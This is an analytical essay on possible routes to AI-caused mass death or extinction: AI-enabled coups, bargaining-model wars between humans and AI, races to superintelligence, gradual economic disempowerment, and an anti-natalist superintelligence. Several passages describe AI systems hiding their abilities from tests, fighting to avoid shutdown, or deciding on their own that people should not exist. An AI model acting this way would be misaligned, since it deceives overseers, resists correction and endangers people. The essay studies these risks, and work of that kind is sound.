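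A coup could lead to mass death if people fought back and the new ruler crushed them with weapons that carry out every order. Even without a rebellion, the ruler might let people starve. Most dictators have depended on their subjects for food, taxes and soldiers, so they had a reason to keep many of those subjects alive. A ruler with machines to do the work and fight the wars would lose much less if people starved.

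The new ruler might also have an unusual idea of a better world. AI Impacts notes that people who agree on what is good today might want very different things if they had far more power. A utilitarian and a Christian may both work to reduce poverty now, but with enough power, each might create a future the other would see as a disaster. The Christian might devote most of the world's resources to glorifying God, while the utilitarian might replace all humans with systems that produce pleasure more efficiently.

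A coup is less likely to lead to extinction than to mass death, because the ruler is a human who presumably wants to live. Most rulers also want families, followers and admirers. A dictator who killed everyone except 10,000 loyal supporters would commit omnicide without causing extinction.

Humanity would go extinct only if the ruler wanted everyone dead, or made a mistake that killed the supporters too. In the earlier illustration, one person in 100 million wanted to kill everyone. Even if that wish were a thousand times more common among people able to carry out a coup, only one in 100,000 of them would have it. But the wish would be far more dangerous in a ruler than in a cult member, because a ruler whose AI controlled the world would have years to hunt down any survivors.

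## Could a war over AI, or with it, kill everyone?

Wars often kill far more people than their leaders intended. Humans might fight AI systems, states might fight over who builds superintelligence first, and companies or AI systems might fight governments or one another. Such a war could kill everyone even if every weapon did exactly what its owner told it to do and nobody wanted extinction.

However, most disputes end without fighting, because even the winner of a war loses lives and money. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what stops two rational opponents from agreeing beforehand to a settlement that would spare them both these losses. Political scientists call his framework the bargaining model of war.

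### Why rational opponents sometimes fight

Suppose two sides are dividing $100. Each can reject any offer and go to war, which costs each side $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning everything. War is then worth $0.5 \times 100 - 20 = 30$ dollars to each of them, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

In general, let $p$ be the chance that side A would win, and let $c_A$ and $c_B$ be the costs of war to A and B as shares of the prize. Both sides prefer peace if A's share $x$ satisfies

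$$p - c_A < x < p + c_B.$$

This range always exists because fighting harms both sides and, by assumption, neither side enjoys gambling. To explain a war between rational opponents, we therefore have to explain why they couldn't agree on a split within it.

One possible reason is private information. If each side were certain of winning, each would value war at $80, and no division of $100 could satisfy both. They could try to correct the mistake by talking, but a weak side has an incentive to claim that it is strong. Baliga and Sjöström conclude in *Causes of War* (2024) that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when the sides have different information about the balance of power.

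Another reason for war is that the prize may be impossible to divide, like the Spanish throne. Fearon finds this less convincing, because the sides could pay compensation, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that indivisible prizes are really a commitment problem. A lottery with the same odds as the war would give each side the same chance of the prize without the destruction, but the loser might refuse to hand it over.

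The remaining reason, an inability to make binding promises, matters most when one side is quickly becoming stronger.

### Fighting now to avoid a worse peace later

Suppose humans and a group of AI systems are disputing resources worth 1 in total. If humans fight now, they have a 0.5 chance of winning but lose 0.2 from the fighting either way, so war is worth $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$ to them. If they wait, their chance of winning falls to 0.05, and each side would lose 0.1 from a war. The AI systems could then expect $0.95 - 0.1 = 0.85$ from fighting, so they would leave humans at most 0.15.

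The AI might offer humans everything in the meantime. If the present counts for 0.1 of the total and the future for 0.9, the best peace humans can hope for is worth

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.15 = 0.235.$$

This is less than 0.3, so humans attack.

If the AI would also lose 0.2 from a war now, both sides would do better with a permanent split of 31% for humans and 69% for the AI. The AI would willingly promise this today, but humans know that it would gain by breaking the promise once it was stronger. The two sides may therefore fight even if they understand each other's strength and motives perfectly.

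Fearon points out that the weakening side may fight even if it doesn't expect the other to attack later, because it fears the peace it will have to accept. In 1914, German leaders accepted a serious risk of war partly because Russia's military power was growing. Russia could have promised to hold back in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced such a promise.

The result depends on the numbers. Humans would keep the peace if a war now did them more than 0.265 in damage, or if the present counted for more than about 18% of the total. A war that might kill everyone could easily do that much damage, which is a strong reason not to start one. But fear of extinction can also make war more attractive. If humans expected the AI to take everything once it was strong enough, peace would be worth only 0.1 to them, and they would fight if the damage from war were below 0.4.

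### Humans against AI

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein argues that information and commitment problems would be unusually severe between humans and AI. He considers AI systems with roughly human-level power, the ability to reason about an opponent's choices, and goals that conflict with ours. Such goals could result from failed training or from a developer's choice. An AI that faithfully served one group could come into conflict with everyone else, though this would really be a war against the people who controlled it.

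People would find it hard to estimate their chances in such a war, because an AI's score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a probability of military victory and no war of this kind has ever been fought. People who think of AI as a docile tool may also overestimate their chances and see no need to bargain.

AI systems could have a reason to encourage the mistake. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, considers people who would halt a highly capable AI if they recognised it as one. Let $V$ be the value to the AI of continuing, and $\eta$ the chance that a test exposes any attempt to hide its abilities. If highly capable AIs are uncommon enough, all of them hide their abilities whenever doing so costs less than

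$$(1-\eta)V.$$

This applies to any AI that values continuing to exist, whether or not it cares about people. The tests then don't show how strong an AI is, and people who discover that it has hidden its abilities can't infer that it is hostile.

The commitment problem would be severe because AI could become more powerful very suddenly. Goldstein cites work by Fearon which suggests that rational opponents can often bargain through a gradual change in power, but that sudden changes are more dangerous. Some compromises would also change the balance of power themselves. An AI would become weaker by agreeing to keep its off switch, and it could demand more next time if it won permission to improve itself a little.

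There might also be an advantage in attacking first. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Let $p_f$ be A's chance of winning if A strikes first, and $p_s$ its chance if B does. No peaceful split is stable if

$$p_f - p_s > c_A + c_B.$$

For example, suppose humans would win 80% of the time if they struck first and 30% of the time if the AI did. That difference of 50 percentage points would rule out peace if war caused each side losses worth 20% of what was at stake, because the difference is larger than their combined losses of 40%.

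*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) applies a similar model to shutdown. People choose to trust an AI or shut it down, and the AI chooses to cooperate or fight. An AI that expects people to shut it down soon has more to gain from fighting, and people who suspect this have more reason to shut it down first.

Fearon doubts that the advantage of attacking first often causes war by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders greatly overrated this advantage, they did not conclude that war was inevitable. He notes that they had already lived at peace with the same weapons. That is less reassuring about AI, because neither side would have lived with the new weapons for long.

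### From limited war to extinction

Two sides can be at war and still hold back. Goldstein illustrates the choice with a game in which each side decides between limited and total war. Its payoffs are:

| | Opponent fights a limited war | Opponent fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| **You fight a limited war** | 0.4 | 0 |
| **You fight a total war** | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Let $q$ be the chance that your opponent holds back. Holding back gives you $0.4q$ on average, while total war gives you $0.3q + 0.1(1-q)$. Holding back is therefore better only if $q$ is more than one half.

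Human armies can often rely on limits that both sides recognise, such as a national border, the distinction between soldiers and civilians, or the rule against using nuclear weapons. These limits work partly because each side can retaliate in kind. An AI might have no civilians or cities for people to spare in return, and its data centres might be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica, so that a war could be fought over its borders. This might help limit a war, but it would also give the AI a place to build an industry that didn't need people.

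Total war, in the sense of trying to make the enemy completely unable to fight, doesn't require killing every human. An AI could go further more easily than a human army because some weapons harm people but not machines. An army that releases a deadly disease endangers its own population, while an AI would risk losing only the people it still needed. It would still have to reach the survivors to cause extinction.

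Goldstein restricts the argument to AI with human-level power because the stronger side loses less in a war as its advantage grows. In an online discussion of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, one commenter compared dealing with a vastly more powerful AI to negotiating with a hurricane. The bargaining model is therefore most informative about the period before superintelligence, when people could still win a war or prevent one.

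### Could trade keep the peace?

Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), describe that period as a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other side does, each side does better by attacking, yet both would be better off if neither attacked. They propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue, which corporations already have.

They reject the simpler idea of giving AI a right not to be switched off. People couldn't credibly promise to respect it, and it would benefit the AI only by making people worse off. A contract in which each side promised not to destroy the other would fail too, because a side that had been destroyed couldn't sue. Small, repeated exchanges avoid this problem. For example, people might provide computing power in return for a cancer treatment. A court can enforce each deal, and an attack would end all future ones.

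Suppose, to use invented numbers, that trade is worth 2 a year to an AI, and that it values each year at 95% of the year before. All its future trade is then worth

$$\frac{2}{1-0.95} = 40.$$

If the AI could gain 30 from war, it would keep trading, because trade would be worth more in total. But if people became less useful and trade were worth only 1 a year, that total would fall to 20 and the AI would attack.

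Mohseni develops this objection into a general condition. Let $\theta$ be the fraction of its output that the AI could still produce without people. An AI that doesn't care about people will give up at most $1-\theta$ of the resources to keep their cooperation. If people need a share $x_h$ to be as well off as they were before AI, trade can provide this only if

$$x_h < 1-\theta.$$

Suppose people need 20% of an AI's output. An AI that would lose 30% of its output without them could give them that much and still be better off, while one that would lose 10% would not be willing to. This condition doesn't depend on how capable the AI is, so a brilliant AI that depends on human workers could be a better partner than a mediocre one that doesn't. People would also have some leverage if they could damage the AI in a conflict, but the same amount of damage would matter less to an AI as its total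 output grew.

Salib and Goldstein expect people to remain useful for longer than many commentators think. But according to Mohseni, a later version of their article sets aside the most capable AIs, which "may simply not need anything from humans". Economic rights might therefore reduce the risk of war for a time without restraining a superintelligence. They might also shorten that time, since an AI that could earn money and own property could buy the robots that would make it independent of people.

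Mohseni's condition is about living standards, though, and people may survive a fall in theirs. An AI that could achieve all its goals without taking anything from people would leave them no worse off.

Mohseni recommends binding AI to commitments while people can still halt its development. In the worked example, a device that forced the AI to leave humans 31% would remove their reason to attack. But the device would have to keep working against a system that might outthink whoever enforced it.

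### Attacking a rival's AI project

The worked case also applies to two states if one is about to build an obedient superintelligence. The other may expect to be dominated permanently and decide to fight while it still can. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Aguirre argues that a race to AGI would greatly increase the chance of a large war because the participants would see the stakes as existential.

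In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a way to deter such a race. They expect states to respond to a rival's bid for AI dominance with sabotage, from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. If every state knows this, none has much to gain from making the bid. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

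In the bargaining model, the threat of sabotage helps by preventing the change in power that would make war attractive. But it works only if governments can tell how close their rivals are to superintelligence. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that would be hard to miss, but a saboteur would have to act on uncertain evidence before a rival built superintelligence. An attack on an ordinary data centre could start the war that the policy was supposed to prevent. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued against the policy in a 2025 response, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. David Abecassis, in an article for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identified changes the proposal would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

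*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that states would attack a rival's AI project. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a project. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over research that appears harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might take a similar risk if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Taiwan is another possible cause of war because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

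The calculation depends heavily on how much damage a nuclear war would do. Suppose an attack had a 50% chance of stopping the rival, but the attacker would lose 0.8 in the war that followed. Attacking would be worth $0.5 - 0.8 = -0.3$, which is worse than getting none of the disputed resources. A rational government would attack only if it expected something even worse from peace, such as the death of its whole population. Warnings that a rival's AI could kill everyone might therefore make a preventive attack seem reasonable, though they might also lead a government to support a joint halt.

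Governments could also fear losing their nuclear weapons to an attack. Rendall and colleagues report concerns that AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, allowing an enemy to destroy them before they were used. Fearon argued in 2025 that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence used them. He may be right, but a government that believed otherwise might still launch its missiles too early in a crisis.

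*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could make its promises to rivals more believable. One possibility is to write respect for other states' sovereignty into the specifications for how AI systems should behave. Current training methods sometimes fail to make models follow their specifications, so better training would help. But a rival would also need to verify that the system in use had that specification and that its owner couldn't replace the specification later.

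A nuclear war by itself would probably leave survivors, so a war between states would need something else to cause extinction. One candidate is loss of control, which Rendall and colleagues describe as the new danger of an AI arms race. A government that is losing has a strong reason to hand its weapons to AI systems it hasn't properly tested. They note that automated nuclear decision-making might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. They also find that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, which would give the United States a chance to avoid provoking a race.

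### Automated armies and private ones

Critch and Tsimerman tell a story in which a war between states continues after people can no longer stop it. Robots make countries more self-sufficient, so the countries trade less and have less to lose from fighting. Each country guards its borders with millions of drones under AI command. To appear tough in negotiations, leaders program the drones to attack automatically if anyone crosses certain lines. One violation triggers a response that crosses another line, and leaders who want to stop the exchange fear looking weak. The machines keep fighting until almost everyone is dead.

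A leader who automates a threat makes it easier to believe, which can help in bargaining. But the drones will also carry out the threat after an accident, when both governments would rather stop. Whether a small clash grows depends on how strongly each side responds. If every response is 1.5 times as large as the attack before it, ten rounds of retaliation multiply the violence by

$$1.5^{10} \approx 58.$$

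If each response is only 0.8 times as large as the one before, the responses shrink to about a tenth of the original size over the same ten rounds. Governments could prevent the worst of this escalation by programming their systems to respond less forcefully or to wait for human approval.

The story is less convincing about how nearly everyone dies. Drones need fuel, ammunition and spare parts, so the war would last only as long as automated factories could supply them. Drones programmed to defend borders would also not need to search remote or neutral countries for survivors. Extinction would require weapons that spread by themselves, or orders to kill people wherever they were.

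In Critch and Tsimerman's other war story, companies fight governments. Robotics companies learn to mine and manufacture everything they need, and their employees become more loyal to their company than to their country. One company destroys a foreign state's spy drones and counterattacks without permission. When its own government sends law enforcement to take control, the company secretly launches a cyberattack on that government. The government finds out and uses military force, and other companies take up arms against their own governments. One of these companies releases deadly diseases, keeping a vaccine to protect its staff and to bargain with. The negotiations fail, and most humans die.

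This war would result from both an information problem and a commitment problem. Nobody knows how well the companies can defend themselves, and a company that surrendered its robots couldn't be sure of being spared. But releasing the disease before making a deal is a strange way to bargain, since the threat is most useful while the company can still withdraw it. If the vaccine works, the employees survive. The war would cause extinction only if the vaccine failed, other isolated groups died too, or the survivors could not rebuild.

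AI systems might also fight each other. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) suggests that advanced AIs could make credible commitments that humans can't. This could solve the problem in the worked case, because a growing AI could bind itself to a fair split. It could also lead to conflict if two AIs each committed in advance to demanding 60% of the same resources.

People would be especially vulnerable in such a war because, in the bargaining model, only the bargainers' own losses discourage them from fighting. Suppose each AI would lose 1% of the disputed resources in a war that also destroyed the farmland people depend on for food. If neither AI cared about people, the range of acceptable deals would be only two percentage points wide. If each AI overestimated its chance of winning by slightly more than one percentage point, no deal would satisfy both.

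## Could people die out because AI replaces them in the economy and the state?

People could lose what they live on without a war or a takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how this might happen as AI replaces people in a long series of small steps, none intended as an attack.

Kulveit and colleagues start by arguing that voting and consumer choice only partly explain why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. Another reason, they think, is that these institutions can't run without people. A company has to pay its workers enough to live on. A government that lets its citizens starve loses taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

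AI removes this need, as it does for the leader of a coup, but here nobody has to be trying to seize power. Each replacement makes sense to whoever decides on it, because the AI does the job better or for less money. Once machines have replaced enough people, nobody in charge has a practical reason to keep the population fed.

AI could also replace people in culture. Ideas have always needed living people to spread them, so ideas that ruin their followers tend to die out. The Shakers, an American sect that required celibacy, have almost disappeared. If AI systems wrote most of what people read and passed ideas to one another, an idea could spread widely even if it was bad for every human who believed it.

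People can normally use one institution to correct another. For example, workers who lose their jobs can vote for a government that taxes their former employers. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to get harder because losing influence over one institution weakens people's influence over the others. A company can spend the money it makes through AI on lobbying and on media that shape what voters want, and a government that depends on taxes from such companies has a reason to protect them. At some point, people can no longer regain their lost influence in practice.

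### Three earlier versions

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano imagined that AI would make people much better at achieving whatever they can measure. Reported crime is easier to measure than crime, and profit is easier to measure than benefit to customers. AI systems that pursue these measures hard enough would reduce crime reports without making anyone safer, and raise profits by manipulating customers and regulators. People would notice something was wrong but gradually lose the ability to correct it. This version is close to a training failure, since the systems learn to pursue a stand-in for what people want.

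Critch's 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* gives competition a larger role. In its scenario, companies automate their management, and those that automate fully outgrow the others. The fully automated companies increasingly trade with each other, for example by selling steel for robots that mine more ore. Critch calls the resulting network the production web. People struggle to shut it down because they depend on it and it defends itself well. It eventually uses up or ruins things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

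In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks uses evolution to explain the same drift. Natural selection can occur without genes if individuals differ (variation), later ones resemble earlier ones (retention), and some kinds leave more copies than others (differential fitness). AI systems meet the first two conditions because developers make many versions and base new ones on old ones. Whether selection harms people depends on the third condition, meaning which systems companies and armies choose to copy.

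Selection can work quickly if the differences are large. Suppose 1% of firms' output comes from fully automated firms, and that these grow by a factor $g$ relative to the rest each year. They reach half of all output after $n$ years, where

$$g^n = 99.$$

This takes about 48 years if they gain 10% a year on their rivals, and less than seven if they double relative to their rivals every year.

Hendrycks expects competition to favour AI systems that deceive people and seek power, but the three conditions alone don't imply this. Dog breeding has met the same conditions for thousands of years, and most dogs are gentle with people because breeders chose which ones had puppies. Developers and customers now make a similar choice about AI systems. They would lose that control if they could no longer tell a loyal system from a deceptive one, or if insisting on loyalty meant that less careful rivals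 would put them out of business.

### Farmland for machines

Losing influence doesn't kill people unless something also cuts them off from food, water or air. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that handing over decisions doesn't even show that people have lost power permanently, since they may keep the right to overrule the machines and the means to replace them.

In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario of unintentional omnicide, people die because land becomes too valuable to use for growing their food. It begins with language models answering business letters. Humanoid robots become common, people befriend them, and some countries give them legal rights. In 2030, fleets of unionised robots join the workforce as legal persons, and they soon become the main producers and consumers. Farming then earns less than covering the fields with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines. People can't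 outbid the robots for food or outvote them. Within a few years of the end of farming, most of those still alive starve or die of other side effects, such as pollution that doesn't harm machines.

The robots in the story have pledged to give their earnings to charity, and those earnings could easily buy food for everyone. People would therefore die out only if the pledges lapsed or the charities lost interest in people.

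A landowner might prefer solar panels to wheat because they could bring in more revenue. As a rough illustration, suppose a hectare grows 5 tonnes of wheat a year, which sells for $1,000 at $200 a tonne. The same hectare might hold half a megawatt of solar panels and produce about 700 megawatt-hours of electricity a year, which sells for $35,000 at $50 per megawatt-hour.

| Use of one hectare | Yearly output | Price | Yearly revenue |
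|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 5 tonnes | $200 a tonne | $1,000 |
| Solar panels | 700 megawatt-hours | $50 a megawatt-hour | $35,000 |

The comparison leaves out costs. Half a megawatt of panels costs several hundred thousand dollars to install, so most of the $35,000 goes to paying for them. It also leaves out that panels don't need good soil. The Sahara covers about 900 million hectares, and a company would usually rather build there than fight farmers and planning laws, if it can get the electricity to where it's needed.

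How much farmland solar panels displace also depends on demand for electricity. At 700 megawatt-hours per hectare, panels on about 43 million hectares, or roughly 3% of the world's cropland, could supply all the electricity the world uses today. This small share helps explain why solar power hasn't caused a famine. Electricity use would have to double about five more times before panels covered all the cropland. That would still happen before the nine doublings of energy use at which industrial heat becomes a serious danger.

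Most importantly, food prices would rise as farmland disappeared, until some farmers earned as much per hectare as the solar companies. Ignoring costs, a farmer harvesting 5 tonnes of wheat per hectare would have to sell it for $7,000 a tonne to match the $35,000 from solar power. A person who lived on wheat alone would need about 250 kg a year, so their yearly bill would rise from $50 to $1,750. Many of the world's poorest people couldn't pay that, but farmers would keep growing food for those who could. Feeding eight billion people this way would take about 400 million hectares, a little over a quarter of the world's cropland. So the machines could take most of the cropland without starving anyone, provided everyone could afford food grown on the rest.

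### Would people still earn a living?

Chin draws this route as a flowchart from displaced workers to people who can't afford to survive. Comparative advantage might keep people in work, but it doesn't guarantee them a wage they could live on. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expects comparative advantage to keep people useful in the short term. In the long run, he thinks AI will be so capable and cheap that this "will no longer apply".

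*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the economic reasoning. Companies may be able to copy AI workers faster than they can build factories, so the economy fills up with capable workers who have too little equipment to work with. In a common textbook model, the wage $w$ depends on the amount of capital $K$ and the number of workers $L$, human and artificial:

$$w \propto \left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{1/3}.$$

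If AI multiplied the number of workers by 1,000 while capital stayed the same, wages would fall to a tenth. Someone who now earns $20,000 a year would earn $2,000, barely enough to buy the $1,750 of wheat they need. With 8,000 times as many workers, they would earn $1,000 and go hungry. Wages would recover if capital caught up, and better technology would also raise them, but investment can't create much more land.

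*The AI Risk Spectrum* cites the researcher Matthew Barnett (2025) for a chance of roughly 33% that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and 67% within a century. It attributes these odds to economic models, but they must depend partly on Barnett's judgement, because a model can't be used to work out how likely its own assumptions are to hold.

The textbook model treats people and AI as interchangeable, so it underestimates the demand for people in jobs where customers want a human, such as a priest or a nurse. But those customers are also human, and they would need an income to pay for these services.

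### Would people live off what they own?

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, accepts that people will stop earning wages, but in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he denies that this would disempower everyone. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, competition from new copies may push those wages down to the cost of running a computer, and governments can tax whatever is left. He expects extreme inequality among humans, which differs from what Kulveit and colleagues predict.

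Small savings might go a long way in such an economy. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses the argument that everybody would have equally good AI investment advisers, so everybody's capital would grow at the same rate. If that rate were 25% a year, $1,000 would become

$$1{,}000 \times 1.25^{20} \approx 87{,}000$$

dollars in 20 years. Existing inequalities would last forever, and those who started with nothing would still have nothing.

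Trammell argues in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that returns may not be equal, because the best investments are increasingly in private companies. For example, the Sultan of Oman can invest directly in xAI, but an ordinary American pension plan can't. Trammell thinks essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality after full automation would be a global, highly progressive tax on capital or capital income.

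Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people have a shrinking share of a growing economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't meet their basic needs. Suppose some AI-run companies own themselves and reinvest everything they earn, at 25% a year. People earn the same return but spend a fifth of it, so their wealth grows by 20%. After 50 years, they are about 9,000 times richer. Yet compared with the machines' wealth, theirs has fallen to

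$$\left(\frac{1.20}{1.25}\right)^{50} \approx 0.13$$

of what it was. The extra wealth lets people buy plenty of anything that machines can produce in greater quantities. It may not let them keep their farmland, because the supply is fixed and the machines' bids have grown faster than theirs. Relative disempowerment can therefore become absolute for the things people can't do without, though it would take a very large gap for people 9,000 times richer than today to be unable to buy bread.

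All this depends on machines having money of their own. In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic listed conditions that would make the outcome unlikely and asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power. A co-author replied that the condition concerning AI rights was the most important and the most likely to fail first. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property so that they have less reason to go to war, but the same rights would let them bid against people for land.

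Owners can also lose out without anyone taking their property. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Millidge, 2025) compares people to 18th-century aristocrats, who owned much of the wealth before the industrial revolution and still lost their influence. Kulveit adds, in his reply to Davidson, that it would be hard to choose an index fund that kept up with such a radically changing economy. Davidson answers that people's own AI systems could invest for them, as venture capitalists do now, and that this would fail only if the systems were badly misaligned. That seems right for people who have such a system and access to the same investments.

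Barnett questions whether the comparison with aristocrats is alarming. In a comment on Kulveit's post of the paper, he asked whether a gradual and peaceful loss of power might be good from an impartial point of view, since few people now regret the aristocracy's decline. But the aristocrats' descendants didn't starve, so his objection applies only to a loss of influence that people survive.

### Would governments feed people they don't need?

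Kulveit also replies to Davidson that property and taxes both depend on a state that enforces them. Wages give people some protection against a bad government, because a worker who loses her savings can earn more. A pensioner whose pension disappears may have no other means of support, and full automation would put almost everyone in that position.

Researchers have proposed several ways to provide for people without wages. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) reviews a few, including "universal basic capital", which would give every citizen a stake in the economy, and sovereign wealth funds that collect returns on capital and share them out. It also reports that taxes on corporate profits work badly when companies can move those profits abroad. Davidson suggests that the state give people money raised from AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the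 returns. Their income would then not depend on a new political decision every year.

*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI by the token (the unit of text that language models process), argues that governments should pass such laws before they lose the incentive to do so. Like Kulveit and colleagues, it compares the future to rentier states, which live on income from resources such as oil instead of on their citizens' work. It gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent much of the oil money on public jobs, health care and subsidies.

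Those two countries are evidence that a government can look after people whose labour it hardly needs while giving them little say. The evidence is limited because their rulers still depend on human soldiers and officials and have reason to fear a revolt. A government with automated police would have less reason to fear one, but feeding people would also cost it much less. At present prices, wheat for eight billion people would cost about $400 billion a year, which is under half a percent of the world's economic output. In an economy a hundred times larger, that would be negligible unless competition for land had raised the price of wheat enormously.

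### Would faithful AI prevent it?

In the online discussion, one critic doubted that disempowerment could become complete if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted and such systems cost no more than unfaithful ones. People could ask their AI what would happen if they carried on, hear that they would starve, and ask what to do about it. Davidson makes a similar point about the leaders of states and AI companies. Truthful superintelligent assistants would warn them of the coming disaster, and only a few dozen of these leaders would have to agree to prevent it.

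Kulveit replies that he expects governments and companies to use AI that is loyal to the institution rather than to the person nominally in charge. He thinks that person often serves the institution more than they direct it. For example, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects Britain's taxes, but the King has little say over how much it collects or how the money is spent. A future president might likewise sign whatever the government's AI drafts.

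One participant objected that British kings did not lose their power without noticing. Charles I was executed, Parliament's supporters overthrew James II, and later kings gave up their remaining power partly because they had seen what happened to the others. On this reading, the monarchy's history is closer to a violent takeover followed by surrenders than to gradual disempowerment. Davidson also asks why officials wouldn't notice that the AI was ignoring them and change its goals, and why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal aims, which include protecting its people.

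These are good objections to the idea that everyone could lose power by accident, but they are weaker if people don't want to hear the warnings. Another participant in the discussion suggested that there might be a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", meaning that an AI that satisfies the wishes of unwise people won't make them wise. If somebody prefers not to question a cherished belief, a faithful AI may respect that preference until it is too late. Developers could train AI to give more weight to what people would want on reflection, but they would then be steering their users and might lose customers to companies whose AI was more flattering.

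A simpler reason for doubt, from AI Impacts, is that people already use software that is far better than they are at particular tasks and makes many decisions for them, and this doesn't generally seem to disempower them. But spreadsheets and navigation systems don't run the companies that use them, so the same may not be true of AI that runs companies.

### Resistance before it is too late

Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways in which one loss leads to another. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback in their account runs in only one direction. In a real society, some people would also organise against what was happening, and their resistance could slow it, reverse it or turn it into open conflict. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause such upheaval before the AI arrives.

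The critic who asked about shareholders also asked what would stop a politician from winning an election on the slogan that "everyone is starving while we build gold statues" for AI gods. It's hard to think of anything that would in a country that still holds real elections. Starvation is also much easier to notice than a slow change in who writes the laws. Davidson therefore thinks that people can deal with much of the problem as it appears, with far better information than they have now, whereas a sudden takeover might leave no time to respond.

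But people would have to respond while they still had the power to. People with no property would suffer first, and their strikes would no longer cost anyone money, while the owners of AI might be doing well. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* predicts that people will keep giving AI more power even if developers solve alignment, and says humanity would be unlikely to survive for long afterwards. A country that stopped giving AI more power might fall behind its rivals, so governments would have to agree to stop together. Davidson thinks this would be easier than it sounds, because a few large states and companies would deal with one another repeatedly and could punish anyone who cheated.

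Replacing people with AI in the economy and the state can cause mass death without causing extinction. If governments failed to provide for people without property, billions could starve, while the owners of the machines could afford food at almost any price. Davidson notes that, in the worst case, leaders could sit in a bunker while their AI systems competed outside, and collect the gains later. He guesses that all humans losing power even though alignment is solved is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

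Everyone would die only if the owners lost their property too, or stopped caring whether they survived. Davidson tried to construct a story in which they stop caring. Over many decades of competition, people come to believe that their country's AI is superior to them and worth preserving at any cost, and they take warnings that they will die as personal attacks. He found the story coherent but unlikely, partly because most people have a strong instinct to survive.

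## Could a superintelligence decide on moral grounds that people should not exist?

In Davidson's story, people come to believe that AI matters more than their own survival. A superintelligence might reach a similar belief through moral reasoning, even if its developers succeeded in making it wise and kind.

### A benevolent AI that wants no more births

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, imagines a superintelligence that understands ethics better than any human and fully respects the values people gave it. Anti-natalism is the view that it is bad to bring new people into existence, and the AI arrives at it in four steps:

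1. Conscious creatures suffer, and fail to get what they want, much more often than they realise. Almost none of them has a life that is good or even neutral on balance.
2. Suffering is not just the opposite of happiness, because it brings an urgent need for change and a sense of losing control. Most people already feel that helping someone in pain is more urgent than making a contented person happier. The AI infers that they care most about reducing suffering.
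3. Nobody can suffer from not existing.
4. It would therefore be best for all future conscious beings on Earth if they never came to exist.

Most people would reply that they are glad to be alive. The AI would attribute this to what Metzinger calls "existence bias". Evolution has made us do almost anything to stay alive, whether or not it is good for us.

Metzinger wants to show only that the scenario is free of contradiction. He says it is not a prediction, and he gives it no probability. The scenario doesn't require objective moral facts, since the AI is only trying to make people's existing moral intuitions consistent.

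He admits that the first step may be false, or that people could make it false. Meditation, new drugs or changes to the brain might make their lives clearly worth living, and a superintelligence could help. Wild animals would still suffer, but that is a poor reason to get rid of humans, the only species that might one day help those animals.

If evolution gave people an existence bias, which makes them overrate their lives, their saying that life is good is poor evidence that it is. But the bias isn't evidence that life is bad either, so the AI needs some other way to measure how well a life is going. Lukas Gloor, in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, argues that the AI's developers would have to choose how it measures this before it could start. If it learned people's values from what they choose, it would never find an existence bias, because they choose to live. It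 could instead work out what they would want after careful reflection, but there are many ways to do that, and they would give different results. Gloor thinks existence bias is a reasonable idea, but he objects to judging lives only by how they feel and ignoring people's goals.

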